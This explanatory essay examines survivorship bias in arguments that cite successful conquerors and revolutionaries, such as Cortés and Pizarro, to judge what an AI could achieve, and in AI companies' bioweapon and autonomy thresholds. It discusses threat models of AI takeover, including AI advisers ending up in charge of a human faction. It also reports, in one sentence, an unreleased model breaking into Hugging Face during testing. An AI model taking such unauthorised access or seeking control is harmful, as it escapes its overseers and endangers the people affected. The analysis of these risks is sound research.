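# Survivorship bias in using successful human actors as benchmarks for AI threats

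## Why are successful people and groups used to judge how dangerous an AI could be?

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a filter, such as success, while ignoring those that did not. Farnam Street's *Survivorship Bias* opens with a story from Cicero. A believer in providence points Diagoras, a sceptic, to paintings of people who the believer says were saved at sea by prayer, and Diagoras asks where he can find paintings of those who were shipwrecked. The drowned may have prayed just as hard, but nobody painted them, so a visitor cannot learn from the pictures of survivors whether prayer helps.

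The same error can affect arguments about how capable an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Writers often cite people who achieved a lot with few resources, such as a few hundred soldiers who brought down an empire, or a small party that took a capital by occupying its telephone exchanges and bridges. Each of these is a benchmark actor, meaning a person or group whose achievement a writer uses to judge what an AI of similar capability could do. If the writer leaves out people of similar capability who tried the same thing and failed, the capability needed will tend to look lower than it is.

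Nobody has observed an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control over human affairs that people cannot win back, and there is no established science of takeover. Writers therefore rely on abstract reasoning about what a very capable system might do, and on the record of people who did something comparable. Military science deals with how armies win, there is a science of winning elections in a democracy, and a few books cover how to seize power in a dictatorship. But no field studies in general how one agent among many builds influence and reaches large goals over a long time.

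### The argument in steps

Stripped of its historical detail, the argument usually runs like this:

1. An actor with capability C achieved X.
2. An AI will have at least capability C.
3. So an AI could achieve X.

C might be skill at planning, persuasion or programming, or a modest lead in weapons. X might be a conquest, a coup or the sabotage of a factory.

Much of the dispute is about whether an AI would have the traits that brought successful leaders to power. Sceptics of takeover scenarios argue that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler owed their power less to intelligence than to presence, oratory and personal prowess, and that a system communicating by text or video might not inspire the same loyalty. Defenders reply that AI systems learn social skills from the whole internet and from conversations with millions of people, and that many historical figures ruled through others who held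 the official titles. They concede that these officials sometimes rebelled and the hidden ruler lost everything, but do not say how often. The sceptics also leave out cases, since they do not count the gifted orators who never found a following.

Failed attempts matter most when the argument moves from what people or groups achieved to what an AI with the same capabilities could achieve. If "could" means only that the outcome is possible, one success is enough. If it means that an AI would have a good chance, the argument also needs the premise that actors with those capabilities often succeed. A list of successes cannot support that premise, however long it is, because ten successes could have come from twelve attempts or from a thousand.

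Leaving out the losers also distorts what goes into C. A historian or essayist usually infers a winner's abilities from accounts of the win, and can easily credit skill for what came from luck, allies or the enemy's mistakes. Examining losers with the same skill would show that winning took something more.

The list lacks a base rate, which is the share of attempts in a reference class that succeed. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to inform an estimate about it. An attempt here means one effort towards a stated goal, counted by a rule that the counter fixes before knowing the outcome. In Farnam Street's example of roulette, a player wins one game in 38, or 2.63 percent, and a winner's belief in lucky numbers doesn't change that rate. The rate is easy to calculate because everyone agrees which games to count. For seizures of power, someone has to choose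 the reference class. The Bolshevik takeover of October 1917 belongs among Russian uprisings, among revolts by small disciplined parties, and among seizures of power in states that were losing a war. The success rate may differ a good deal between these classes.

### Historical precedents for takeover

People use benchmark actors for two purposes, and conquerors and revolutionaries serve only one of them. They stand in for a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts on its own account and pursues goals its developers did not intend. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) is a broad recent collection of precedents. The essay covers thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, could go wrong, and pairs each with "concrete precedents where a similar pattern has already caused serious harm". Cases are therefore included because the harm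 happened. Choosing cases because they had the result to be explained is selection on the outcome, which political scientists call selection on the dependent variable.

Miller's precedents for takeover include Cortés and Pizarro, the Portuguese trading empire, the Normans at Hastings, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks and Bismarck. They also include rabbits in Australia and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators false readings. Most entries end by applying the case to AI. For instance, Miller attributes Cortés's victory to "modest advantages in information, coordination, and willingness to use violence", and argues that a superintelligence would have far larger advantages.

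That last step strengthens the argument in one respect. If an AI's lead over humanity were many times the lead Cortés had, the failures of other small expeditions would be weaker evidence about its prospects. But the step assumes that a larger lead makes success more likely, and that those particular advantages caused Cortés's success. Evidence for either assumption requires comparing successes with failures, but Miller's rule includes only cases in which harm followed.

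How much this matters depends on the claim. Miller's stated aim is to show that worries about superintelligence follow patterns already present in the world, and a collection of harmful cases suits that aim. But the essay also claims that a smarter and better organised newcomer "typically" rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and that revolutionary movements "almost always" find that their most urgent task is to grab power. These are claims about frequency, and the collection can't support them without the total number of such newcomers and movements.

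Some of the failures missing from the list appear within its entries. Miller's account of the Manchu conquest of China begins with Li Zicheng, whose rebels captured Beijing in 1644 and drove the emperor to suicide. A Ming general then allied with the Manchus and helped defeat the rebels. Li failed to hold the capital, but he appears only as background to the Manchus' success. Another entry covers November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the post within five days. Miller reads the episode as a sign of how hard it is to remove a well-placed agent. It also shows people with formal authority trying to take control and failing. The list includes Napoleon and Caesar too, although a coalition eventually removed Napoleon from power and senators killed Caesar, so whether they count as successes depends on the point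 at which they are judged.

### Human actor types in company safety thresholds

AI companies also use human actors to describe who might misuse a model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company judges a given harm likely enough to require action. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in biology needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate protections. Setting a threshold too low therefore delays useful systems for little gain in safety, while setting it too high allows a dangerous system to be released.

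For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all define their thresholds partly by the kind of person the model would help. OpenAI's "High" level concerns meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, given to a "novice", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) refers to individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Google's threshold also depends on whether the model would add expected harm on a severe scale, which combines the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage each success does.

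| Company | Who gets help at the main biological threshold | Who gets help at a higher threshold | Stated point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 (higher threshold) |
| Google | Low to medium resourced actors | No higher threshold | No generative AI |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Tools available in 2021 (main threshold) |

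OpenAI's wording is the oldest of the three and may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had decided to replace the framework. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In September, however, OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the 2025 definition. For cyberattacks, that definition is based only on what the model can do and doesn't mention any type of human actor.

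The last column of the table matters because these thresholds depend on uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system rather than other available tools. If 2% of groups of a certain kind would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 5% would succeed with a given model, the uplift is three percentage points. A company will generally find more uplift if it compares its model with the tools of 2021 than if it compares it with everything a student can use today, including other companies' chatbots.

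The human actor here is almost the opposite of Cortés, because the company expects the novice to fail without help. OpenAI makes this explicit in one of its criteria for the risks it tracks most closely, which is that the actor could not have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021. The threshold therefore assumes that such people fail, but none of the three definitions includes a failure rate or the usual cause of failure, which could be missing knowledge, clumsy laboratory work, lack of money or the police. How much difference a model that supplies knowledge would make depends on that cause.

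Anthropic comes closest to answering this question in its higher threshold. It identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to developing novel weapons, and asks whether a model could replace one of the few people, perhaps hundreds, who have that expertise. The model would join a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Anthropic says it means teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". This is a choice of reference class, and its realism can be checked only against the groups that have actually tried, including those that failed.

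*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' definitions and traces how each company applied them. In April 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold still referred to significant help for threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic conceded that month that, read literally, many existing models already gave such help. In May it tightened the definition to its present wording, in its words, "to better track the threat model of concern". It had also said that the lower threshold was too loosely specified for anyone to judge with confidence whether a model had passed it.

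The verdicts so far have differed. Anthropic provisionally treated its lower threshold as crossed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" level but handled the model as if it did. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro fell short. Helen King of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026) that the critical level had still not been reached. The verdicts may all be right, since they concern different models. But Anterola and colleagues point out that the companies often rely on private tests, which makes the verdicts hard for outsiders to check, and that the three lower thresholds agree only in wording.

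Anthropic and Google don't refer to types of human actor in their thresholds for dangers from an AI's own conduct. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how much people rely on the system, what it has access to, and whether it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Google's is met when a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Famous conquerors and plotters are therefore relevant only indirectly, through how the people who write the thresholds imagine a takeover.

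Thresholds for automated AI research also use human benchmarks, but the people are more ordinary. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, and OpenAI's "High" level is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Hiring also filters people, but a company can see its own staff fail every week, while nobody can observe the expeditions and conspiracies that left no record.

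## What goes wrong when failed attempts are left out?

Suppose a writer lists ten small groups that seized power, all with roughly the same modest capability, C. The writer might be using the list to support any of three claims:

- Success is possible at capability C.
- Success is likely at capability C.
- Capability C caused the success.

One real case is enough to show that something is possible, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, uses the Spanish conquests partly in this way. But the case has to meet the conditions in the claim. If a small group won with the quiet support of half the army's generals, its victory is evidence about small groups with that kind of support and doesn't show what a group without it could do.

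Estimating how likely groups with C are to succeed also requires data on groups that had C and failed. Showing that C helped them succeed requires data on groups that lacked C as well. For example, all ten groups on the list may have kept their plans secret. That is a reason to think secrecy helped only if groups that disclosed their plans failed more often, and the list contains no group that disclosed its plans and failed.

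To set a capability threshold, a company mainly has to judge how likely a harm is at a given level of capability and believe that reaching that level makes the harm more likely. Otherwise it would have no reason to act at that level rather than at a lower or higher one.

### Labour repression and economic growth

Political scientists were arguing about this problem decades ago. In comparative politics, researchers who wanted to explain revolutions usually picked revolutions to study, and those who wanted to explain fast growth picked countries that had grown fast. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, checked well-known arguments built this way against wider sets of countries.

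She reasons that someone who asks why countries A and B grew faster than countries C to G is looking for something that A and B have and the others lack. Studying only A and B can reveal what they have in common, but not whether the other countries have it too.

Geddes's main example was the claim that repressing labour helps a developing country to grow. Several scholars had concluded this after noticing that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast in years when their governments kept tight control over labour. They suggested that repression might keep exports cheap, reassure foreign investors, or hold down consumption while a country moved into heavier industry. These explanations are plausible, but the scholars had looked only at fast growers, so they couldn't know whether slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as much.

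To find out, Geddes used human rights reports from the US State Department to score developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression. India and Jamaica scored 1 because unions there chose their own leaders and strikes were legal and fairly common. Syria and Benin scored 4, which meant that unions were illegal or under complete government control, strikes hardly ever happened, or violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth in output per person between 1960 and 1982. She left out communist countries because the theory did not cover them. She also left out rich oil exporters, very small countries and countries with long civil wars, because other factors would have strongly affected their growth.

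Geddes's answer depended heavily on which countries she included. The five famous fast growers all had fairly high repression, but among them, more repression did not go with more growth. Among seven East Asian countries it did, with an r² of 0.56, meaning that differences in repression matched a little over half of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, r² fell to 0.07, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Some of the scholars had meant their argument to apply only after a country had industrialised to a certain stage, so Geddes also tested the countries at least as advanced as South Korea and found an r² of 0.01.

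The East Asian result is the most misleading of these because selection for success is harder to notice when someone studies a whole region. East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region came close to choosing fast growth. The same problem arises when a historian studies the founders of European overseas empires. The historian has chosen them by period and place, but also by success, since an expedition that failed founded no empire.

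Geddes argued that the simple pattern linking repression to growth disappears in a more representative sample, and that the scholars would probably have reached different conclusions if they had used one. She did not conclude that repression has no effect on growth. She accepted that a comparison of two variables cannot show that, and that an effect might appear once researchers controlled for other differences between countries.

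Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agreed that a study of fast growers needs slow growers for comparison, but they doubted that selection bias explained Geddes's numbers. Keeping only cases with high outcomes normally makes a relationship look weaker than it is, but Geddes found a stronger relationship in the region with high growth. They suspected that repression might instead have different effects in different kinds of country.

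Collier and Mahoney also questioned which countries she had counted and how she had scored them. The theory covered poorer countries that industrialised by exporting, yet Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines seemed to be missing from her more advanced group. Chile and Argentina counted against the theory because they were repressive and had low growth. But Collier and Mahoney thought intense labour unrest had contributed to the economic crisis in both countries before the repression began, which would fit the theory quite well. They expected the advanced group to show a "substantial positive correlation" if the three Asian countries were added and Chile, Argentina and Uruguay were reinterpreted. They called the overall result ambiguous.

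The figures of 0.07 and 0.01 are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on a few dozen countries at most and a handful of debatable decisions could change them. Geddes's logical point doesn't depend on them, since a common trait among winners is uninformative until someone checks whether the losers share it. But checking the losers means deciding which ones to include and how to score them, and those decisions can matter as much as leaving the losers out.

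### Foreign threats and revolutions

Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's argument about revolutions. In a 1979 book on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, Skocpol found broadly the same path in each. A military threat from abroad pushes the state into reforms, powerful classes resist, and the split at the top gives peasants in self-governing villages a chance to rebel. Skocpol compared these cases with countries that avoided revolution, including Prussia, Japan and Britain, but only for the parts of her argument about classes and villages, not for the link between foreign threats and revolution.

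Many countries have faced threats as serious as the one France faced in the 1780s, and few have had revolutions. Geddes therefore looked for countries with the class structure and village life that Skocpol thought necessary for revolution, and chose nine in Latin America. She counted a threat as serious if a country lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. She found seven such defeats with no revolution afterwards. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted Skocpol's argument.

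Geddes admitted that defeat is a crude measure of threat, and a looser one might make Mexico and Nicaragua fit the theory. But she argued that any measure loose enough to do so would also add dozens of country-years (one country in one year) with a threat but no revolution. Her argument applies to benchmark actors too. A definition of "modest resources" broad enough to include a writer's favourite conqueror also includes many commanders who failed.

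Collier and Mahoney raised the more serious objection that Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952. She expected revolutions elsewhere to have different causes, so the Latin American results were consistent with what she had written, and Geddes never argued that the limits were wrong.

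This is a dispute about the reference class, and anyone who relies on benchmark actors can make the same argument. Someone who cites a successful coup can respond to a list of failed ones by saying that those plotters were a different sort of people. This is sometimes correct, but the argument is legitimate only if the writer defines the narrower class by something other than the outcome, and that class will usually contain failures too.

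In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon reanalyzed Geddes's table fourteen years later and drew almost the opposite conclusion. Geddes had treated the seven defeats without a revolution as evidence against Skocpol. They are evidence against Skocpol's claim if she meant that a threat always leads to revolution. If she meant only that a threat makes revolution more likely, the right test is to compare the rate of revolution with and without a threat.

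One of the eight defeats led to a revolution, or 12.5%. To find the rate without a defeat, Sekhon needed to count the periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution, which Geddes had entered in her table as "all others". Sekhon took the four countries that appeared nowhere else in the table and divided their history since independence into 20-year blocks, which gave about 34 such periods. Adding the two revolutions that happened without a defeat makes a rate of 2 in about 36, or 5.5%. Counting the quiet periods in all nine countries lowers the rate to about 3%. On either count, revolutions were at least twice as common after a defeat.

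The numbers are tiny. If Bolivia's revolution had come four years later, it would have missed the 20-year limit, and the rate after a defeat would have been zero out of eight. Sekhon did not claim that the difference was statistically significant, and accepted Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases, because Skocpol had not supplied the figures for either rate. The recalculation does show that a high failure rate is compatible with a real effect, since seven failures out of eight have to be compared with the failure rate when the supposed cause is absent.

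Even reliable rates would not prove that threats cause revolutions. Sekhon points out that weak states may be more likely both to suffer attacks and to collapse from within. Defeat and revolution would then tend to occur together even if neither led to the other. If well-armed expeditions succeed more often than poorly armed ones, part of the reason may be that rich sponsors also paid for better maps and chose easier targets. Supporting a causal claim requires data on the failures and some reason to think that the successful and unsuccessful groups were otherwise alike.

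### From a list of winners to a chance of success

Sekhon uses an example from the philosopher John Stuart Mill to explain why even a complete list of winners can mislead. Westerly winds blow in England about twice as often as easterly ones. If rain also comes with a westerly wind twice as often, that is no evidence that rain is connected to wind direction, because westerly winds are more common anyway. To tell whether there is a connection, one has to know how often each wind blows when it is dry.

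For attempts, the calculation is Bayes' theorem:

P(success | C) = P(C | success) × P(success) / P(C)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(success | C) is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that the actor has capability C. Setting a threshold requires this probability. P(C | success) is the share of successful actors who had capability C, which can be calculated from a complete list of them. P(success) is the base rate of success, and P(C) is the share of all attempts made by actors with capability C. These last two can't be calculated from a list of successful actors, because both require a count of failed attempts.

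Suppose 1,000 groups try to seize power. Most have low capability, a few have moderate capability, and very few have high capability.

| Capability | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 16 | 2% | 31% |
| Middle | 150 | 15 | 10% | 29% |
| High | 50 | 20 | 40% | 39% |
| All | 1,000 | 51 | 5.1% | 100% |

Of the 800 weak groups, 784 (98%) failed. A historian who knew only about the 51 winners would find that 16 of them (31%) had low capability, and could naturally conclude that weak groups do rather well. Weak groups make up almost a third of the winners because so many of them tried. Putting the figures into the formula gives 0.314 × 0.051 / 0.8 = 0.02, the 2% success rate in the table.

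The historian could not have discovered this by studying the winners more closely. If only 40 weak groups had tried and 16 had succeeded, their success rate would have been 40%, the same as that of the strongest groups. If 16,000 had tried, the rate would have been 0.1%. The list of 51 winners would be identical in all three cases. Even if the historian has heard of some failures, the calculated success rate will still be too high if others left no record.

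A reader who sees only the successful groups could also easily conclude that capability makes little difference. In the table, a high-capability group is 20 times as likely to succeed as a low-capability one, yet the successes include 20 high-capability groups and 16 low-capability ones.

Lists in arguments about AI are often worse than this, because they are not meant to include every winner. A writer who wants examples of people who did much with little will take some of the 16 weak winners and pass over the 35 others. The examples are then selected for weakness as well as success, so the list can't be used even to estimate P(C | success). It can still show that a weak group can succeed.

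### Why weak winners had more luck than usual

Luck here means anything outside the actor's control that affects the result, such as the weather or an enemy's illness. Suppose all three groups have the same distribution of luck, and an attempt succeeds when its luck is good enough to make up for what the actor lacks. Weak groups then succeed only in the luckiest 2% of their attempts, middling groups in the luckiest 10%, and strong groups in the luckiest 40%.

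We can rank the attempts within each group by luck, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The average attempt scores 50. The average winner scores 80 among the strong groups, 95 among the middling groups and 99 among the weak ones. Every winner was luckier than average, and the weak groups needed the most luck to win.

A famous victory by a weak actor is a poor guide to how that actor, or an AI of equal capability, would do next time, because neither could count on the same luck. If all 16 weak winners tried again in similar conditions, with fresh luck, the expected number of successes would be 0.32, with a 72% chance that all of them would fail. For the 20 strong winners, the expected number would be 8.

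This assumes that everything the table leaves out is luck. Some of it may be skill that the historian failed to measure, such as an unusual gift for picking allies. Winners with such a skill would still have it on their next attempt, so their chances would be better than 2%. But then they were not really low-capability actors, and they would be a valid benchmark only for an AI with the same skill.

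Collier and Mahoney show the same effect with an invented graph. In the full set of cases, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause. When they keep only cases where the outcome is at least 120, on a scale that goes up to 200, it rises by only 0.18. Cases with a weak cause reach 120 only if other factors raise the outcome unusually far, and this hides much of the cause's effect even though the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

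Historians and political scientists who study a few cases closely also risk generalising too far. They are good at finding unusual combinations of causes, which cases with extreme outcomes often have. Collier and Mahoney warn against generalising such explanations to ordinary cases, and add that tracing each case in more detail does not solve the problem. Miller attributes Cortés's victory to a few modest advantages. That explanation could be right about Cortés and still be of little help in predicting how other commanders with the same advantages would fare.

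Studies of success are still useful. Geddes thinks they are ideal for working out how something happens and for suggesting possible causes, which researchers can then test on other cases. Collier and Mahoney defend them as the better choice when people know very little about an outcome, because a broad comparison may then measure the wrong things. They also object to colleagues who dismiss such studies completely. AI takeover is very poorly understood, so a close study of past seizures of power is a reasonable way to find out which routes an AI might use, but not how often those routes work.

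The date at which a study ends also matters. Geddes gives the example of an essay on inflation in Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman, which used figures up to 1961. Prices had risen by 33% in 1959, but by only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Hirschman suggested that rival groups might learn over time that their struggle was futile, which would bring inflation under control, but inflation soon climbed again. Collier and Mahoney defend Hirschman, who had also written, in a sentence that Geddes cut from her quotation, that perhaps "nothing is resolved". They add that ending a study at an unusual year causes error but not bias, because the error can go in either direction.

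That defence works for inflation figures, which end when the data run out, but less well for conquerors, because accounts of a conquest tend to stop at the victory. If half of the 16 weak winners in the example lost power again within a year, counting only those who kept it would give 8 successes in 800 attempts and lower the success rate from 2% to 1%.

### How the same numbers can set a threshold too high

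So far the error has exaggerated the danger from weak actors, but it can also make them look less dangerous than they are. Strong groups made 5% of the 1,000 attempts but had 39% of the successes, so successful actors were on average much more capable than everyone who tried. Someone who looks only at the typical successful actor could therefore overestimate how capable an actor must be to succeed.

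The danger is in treating that answer as the minimum. The most common kind of winner in the table is a high-capability group, but a company that concluded only high capability is dangerous would set its threshold above 31 of the 51 successes. If it instead used the median winner, the one in the middle when all 51 are ranked by capability, it would set the threshold at the level of a middling group. That threshold would still miss the 16 successes by weak groups, which is more than the middling groups achieved.

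A list of winners is useful for testing claims about the minimum capability needed to succeed, because such claims imply that success below the minimum is impossible. One weak winner refutes the idea that success requires high capability, regardless of how many others failed. The 16 weak winners are therefore good evidence on this point, even though they were misleading about the likelihood of success.

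A list of successes that includes no weak groups is harder to interpret. It might mean that weak groups cannot succeed, or only that few have tried. If their true success rate were 2%, there would be a 67% chance that 20 attempts would all fail. Twenty failures therefore can't show whether weak groups have a small chance of success or none, and this could matter if the number of attempts rose to several hundred.

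A writer can therefore set a threshold too low by looking at surprising winners and assuming that others like them would usually succeed, or too high by looking at typical winners and assuming that anyone weaker would always fail. Using the 2% success rate avoids both mistakes, but whether 2% is enough to require action depends on how many people will try and how much damage each success would do.

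### The argument from technologies that proved safe

People who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated often make a parallel mistake when they list earlier technologies that caused alarm but turned out well, and infer that AI will too. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, recalled in a public debate in 2023, for example, that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought passengers on a fast train would be unable to breathe. Effective Altruism Forum contributor stepanlos replied that this was survivorship bias.

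Judging whether warnings about new technologies are foolish requires knowing what share of feared technologies proved safe. A list of false alarms can't show this, because it leaves out the alarms that were justified. People who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so nobody mentions airships when arguing that such warnings are foolish. Some pesticides and food additives also turned out to be as harmful as their critics feared. Leaded petrol and tobacco belong in the count too, as cases where people worried too little. Some other technologies became safe because people took the warnings seriously and made rules, so those warnings should not be counted as false alarms.

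People still make this argument in debates about jobs. In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) writes that "Every prior technology revolution generated more employment than it destroyed, on a lag." The examples are cars, which came to employ more Americans than the horse economy had; the printing press, which replaced scribes but created publishing; and electric light, which replaced lamplighters but created the electricity industry.

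The word "every" would answer the objection if Messer had listed all the technological revolutions and identified them without looking at what happened to jobs, but three examples fall well short of that. People also tend to call a technology revolutionary when large industries have grown up around it, and large industries employ many people. A machine that eliminated one trade and created little else would probably not be called revolutionary.

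Messer also cites US unemployment, which was 4.3% in May 2026 and 4.5% in August. Messer calls these rates healthy by historical standards, although the use of AI had spread quickly. Survivorship bias doesn't affect these figures, because they don't depend on a choice of past technologies. But they describe the present, so they give limited guidance on what much more capable systems would do.

People who worry about AI can make the same mistake. A list of warnings that came true, such as those about airships and pesticides, is no more representative than a list of false alarms. They also often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that great scientists can be wrong about what is impossible. To estimate how often they are wrong, one would also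 have to count the cases in which they were right, such as when they rejected designs for perpetual motion machines.

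## Do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show that small forces can win?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, offered three conquests from the early sixteenth century as counterexamples to a claim he had heard from other people who study AI, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarised it, the claim is that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, the conqueror would have to start out as something like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI that begins in a laboratory with very little money would need godlike abilities to catch up.

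### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, hoping to conquer the Aztec Empire and its several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him until the city's people rebelled in 1520 and drove the Spaniards out. The Spaniards took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city where people were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and raised a wider revolt. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side.

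Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He promised he came in peace, ambushed the emperor's escort, and held the emperor hostage for months before killing him and ruling through puppets. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the empire's population at perhaps 10 million. The Spanish force eventually passed 1,000 men but rarely had more than 500 in one place.

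Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about 1,000 European soldiers and got more help from home than Cortés or Pizarro. He wanted to hold the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade rather than conquer whole empires. His enemies already used gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo credits these victories partly to technology, such as steel armour, horses and better ships, but doubts that it was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised on earlier conquests. Pizarro's plan resembled Cortés's, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a hundred years.

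He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, with a tiny share of the resources, a modest lead in technology and cunning, and little knowledge of the place. It can do this even while its leaders are fighting each other. Cortés, for example, had to break off and defeat a Spanish force, twice the size of his own, that had come to arrest him. An AI takeover might therefore need no new physical technology, and might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge.

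Cortés started with 500 men but relied on local allies to take Tenochtitlan. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city, and the two sides were broadly similar in size. Kokotajlo makes this coalition-building central to his June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. The conquests therefore count against the claim that a conqueror must begin with superior power, but Cortés still needed close to equal power by the end.

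People also dispute how large the technical lead was. A listener at the talk suggested that armour which Aztec weapons could not pierce was close to a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times. Those close calls support his view that the lead was small, but they also suggest that Cortés needed a lot of luck.

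### The charge of cherry-picking

Kokotajlo expected readers to object that he had picked his cases because they were successful. He accepted that skill or luck might explain any single great conqueror's success, but he thought it could not be a coincidence that three men from one small region had each beaten a separate empire or group of empires at about the same time, with dozens of lesser conquerors behind them. He added that the conquistadors had not had "many failed attempts and a few successes", since the Americas had only two great empires and there was only one Indian Ocean.

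Three wins from one region are surprising only if few expeditions set out. Suppose Spain and Portugal sent 30 expeditions and each had a 10% chance of success. The chance of at least three successes would be 59%, and all of them would come from the same region and period.

Kokotajlo's argument about talent also leaves out the conquistadors who failed. Lakeman thinks the leaders deserve "a ton of credit" for their extraordinary leadership. Kokotajlo says that exceptional commanders can't be the whole explanation, because that would put too much talent in one small region at one time. But the winners could all have been exceptional even if the average conquistador was ordinary.

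His better evidence was a prediction he made when he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro. As he began the essay, he predicted that similar conquests had happened elsewhere at the time, and he found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. The prediction could have failed, so it deserves some weight. But he was searching for another success, and he would have found Albuquerque just as easily if twenty other Portuguese commanders had failed.

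At the June talk, a listener asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. If the guess is right and those parties count as attempts, Cortés and Pizarro were 2 successes in 8 to 14 attempts, a success rate of 14% to 25%. Someone in the online discussion remembered reading that India had been conquered in 19 of 21 attempts, "or something like that", but neither this figure nor Kokotajlo's came from an actual count.

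### A list that includes failures

Historians have written about enough of these expeditions to allow a rough count. *Extending Conquest History* (Vergara and Quiroz, 2024) reviews books on some of the less famous ones, including Pedro de Alvarado's attempt to seize Quito, in the north of the Inca Empire, and a colony in Venezuela run by the Welsers, a family of German bankers. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) covers Albuquerque's victories and also his defeat at Aden. Even Pizarro succeeded only after two failed expeditions to Peru, according to History Hit's *Who Were the Conquistadors?*

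The table lists 19 armed expeditions that set out between 1510 and 1540 to seize or settle territory in mainland America or Asia. An expedition counts as a success if the invaders took the territory and held it for at least a generation.

| Leader and date | Target | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque, 1510–15 (three attempts) | Goa, Melaka and Hormuz | Usually about 1,000 | Took all three |
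| Albuquerque, 1513 | Aden | Usually about 1,000 | Failed to take the walls and retreated in disorder |
| Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec Empire | About 500, later 1,000 | Won, with at least 80,000 allies |
| Melo, 1522 | China coast | A small fleet | Lost to the Chinese fleet |
| Pedro and Jorge de Alvarado, from 1524 | Guatemala | A few hundred | Won, despite long resistance |
| Pizarro, 1524 and 1526 (two attempts) | Peru | Fewer than 200 each time | Turned back both times |
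| Ayllón, 1526 | Coast of Georgia or South Carolina | About 600 settlers | Gave up within months; about 150 survived |
| Montejo, 1527 and 1531 (two attempts) | Yucatán | A few hundred each time | Withdrew both times |
| The Welsers, from 1528 | Venezuela | Several parties | Failed to found a lasting colony |
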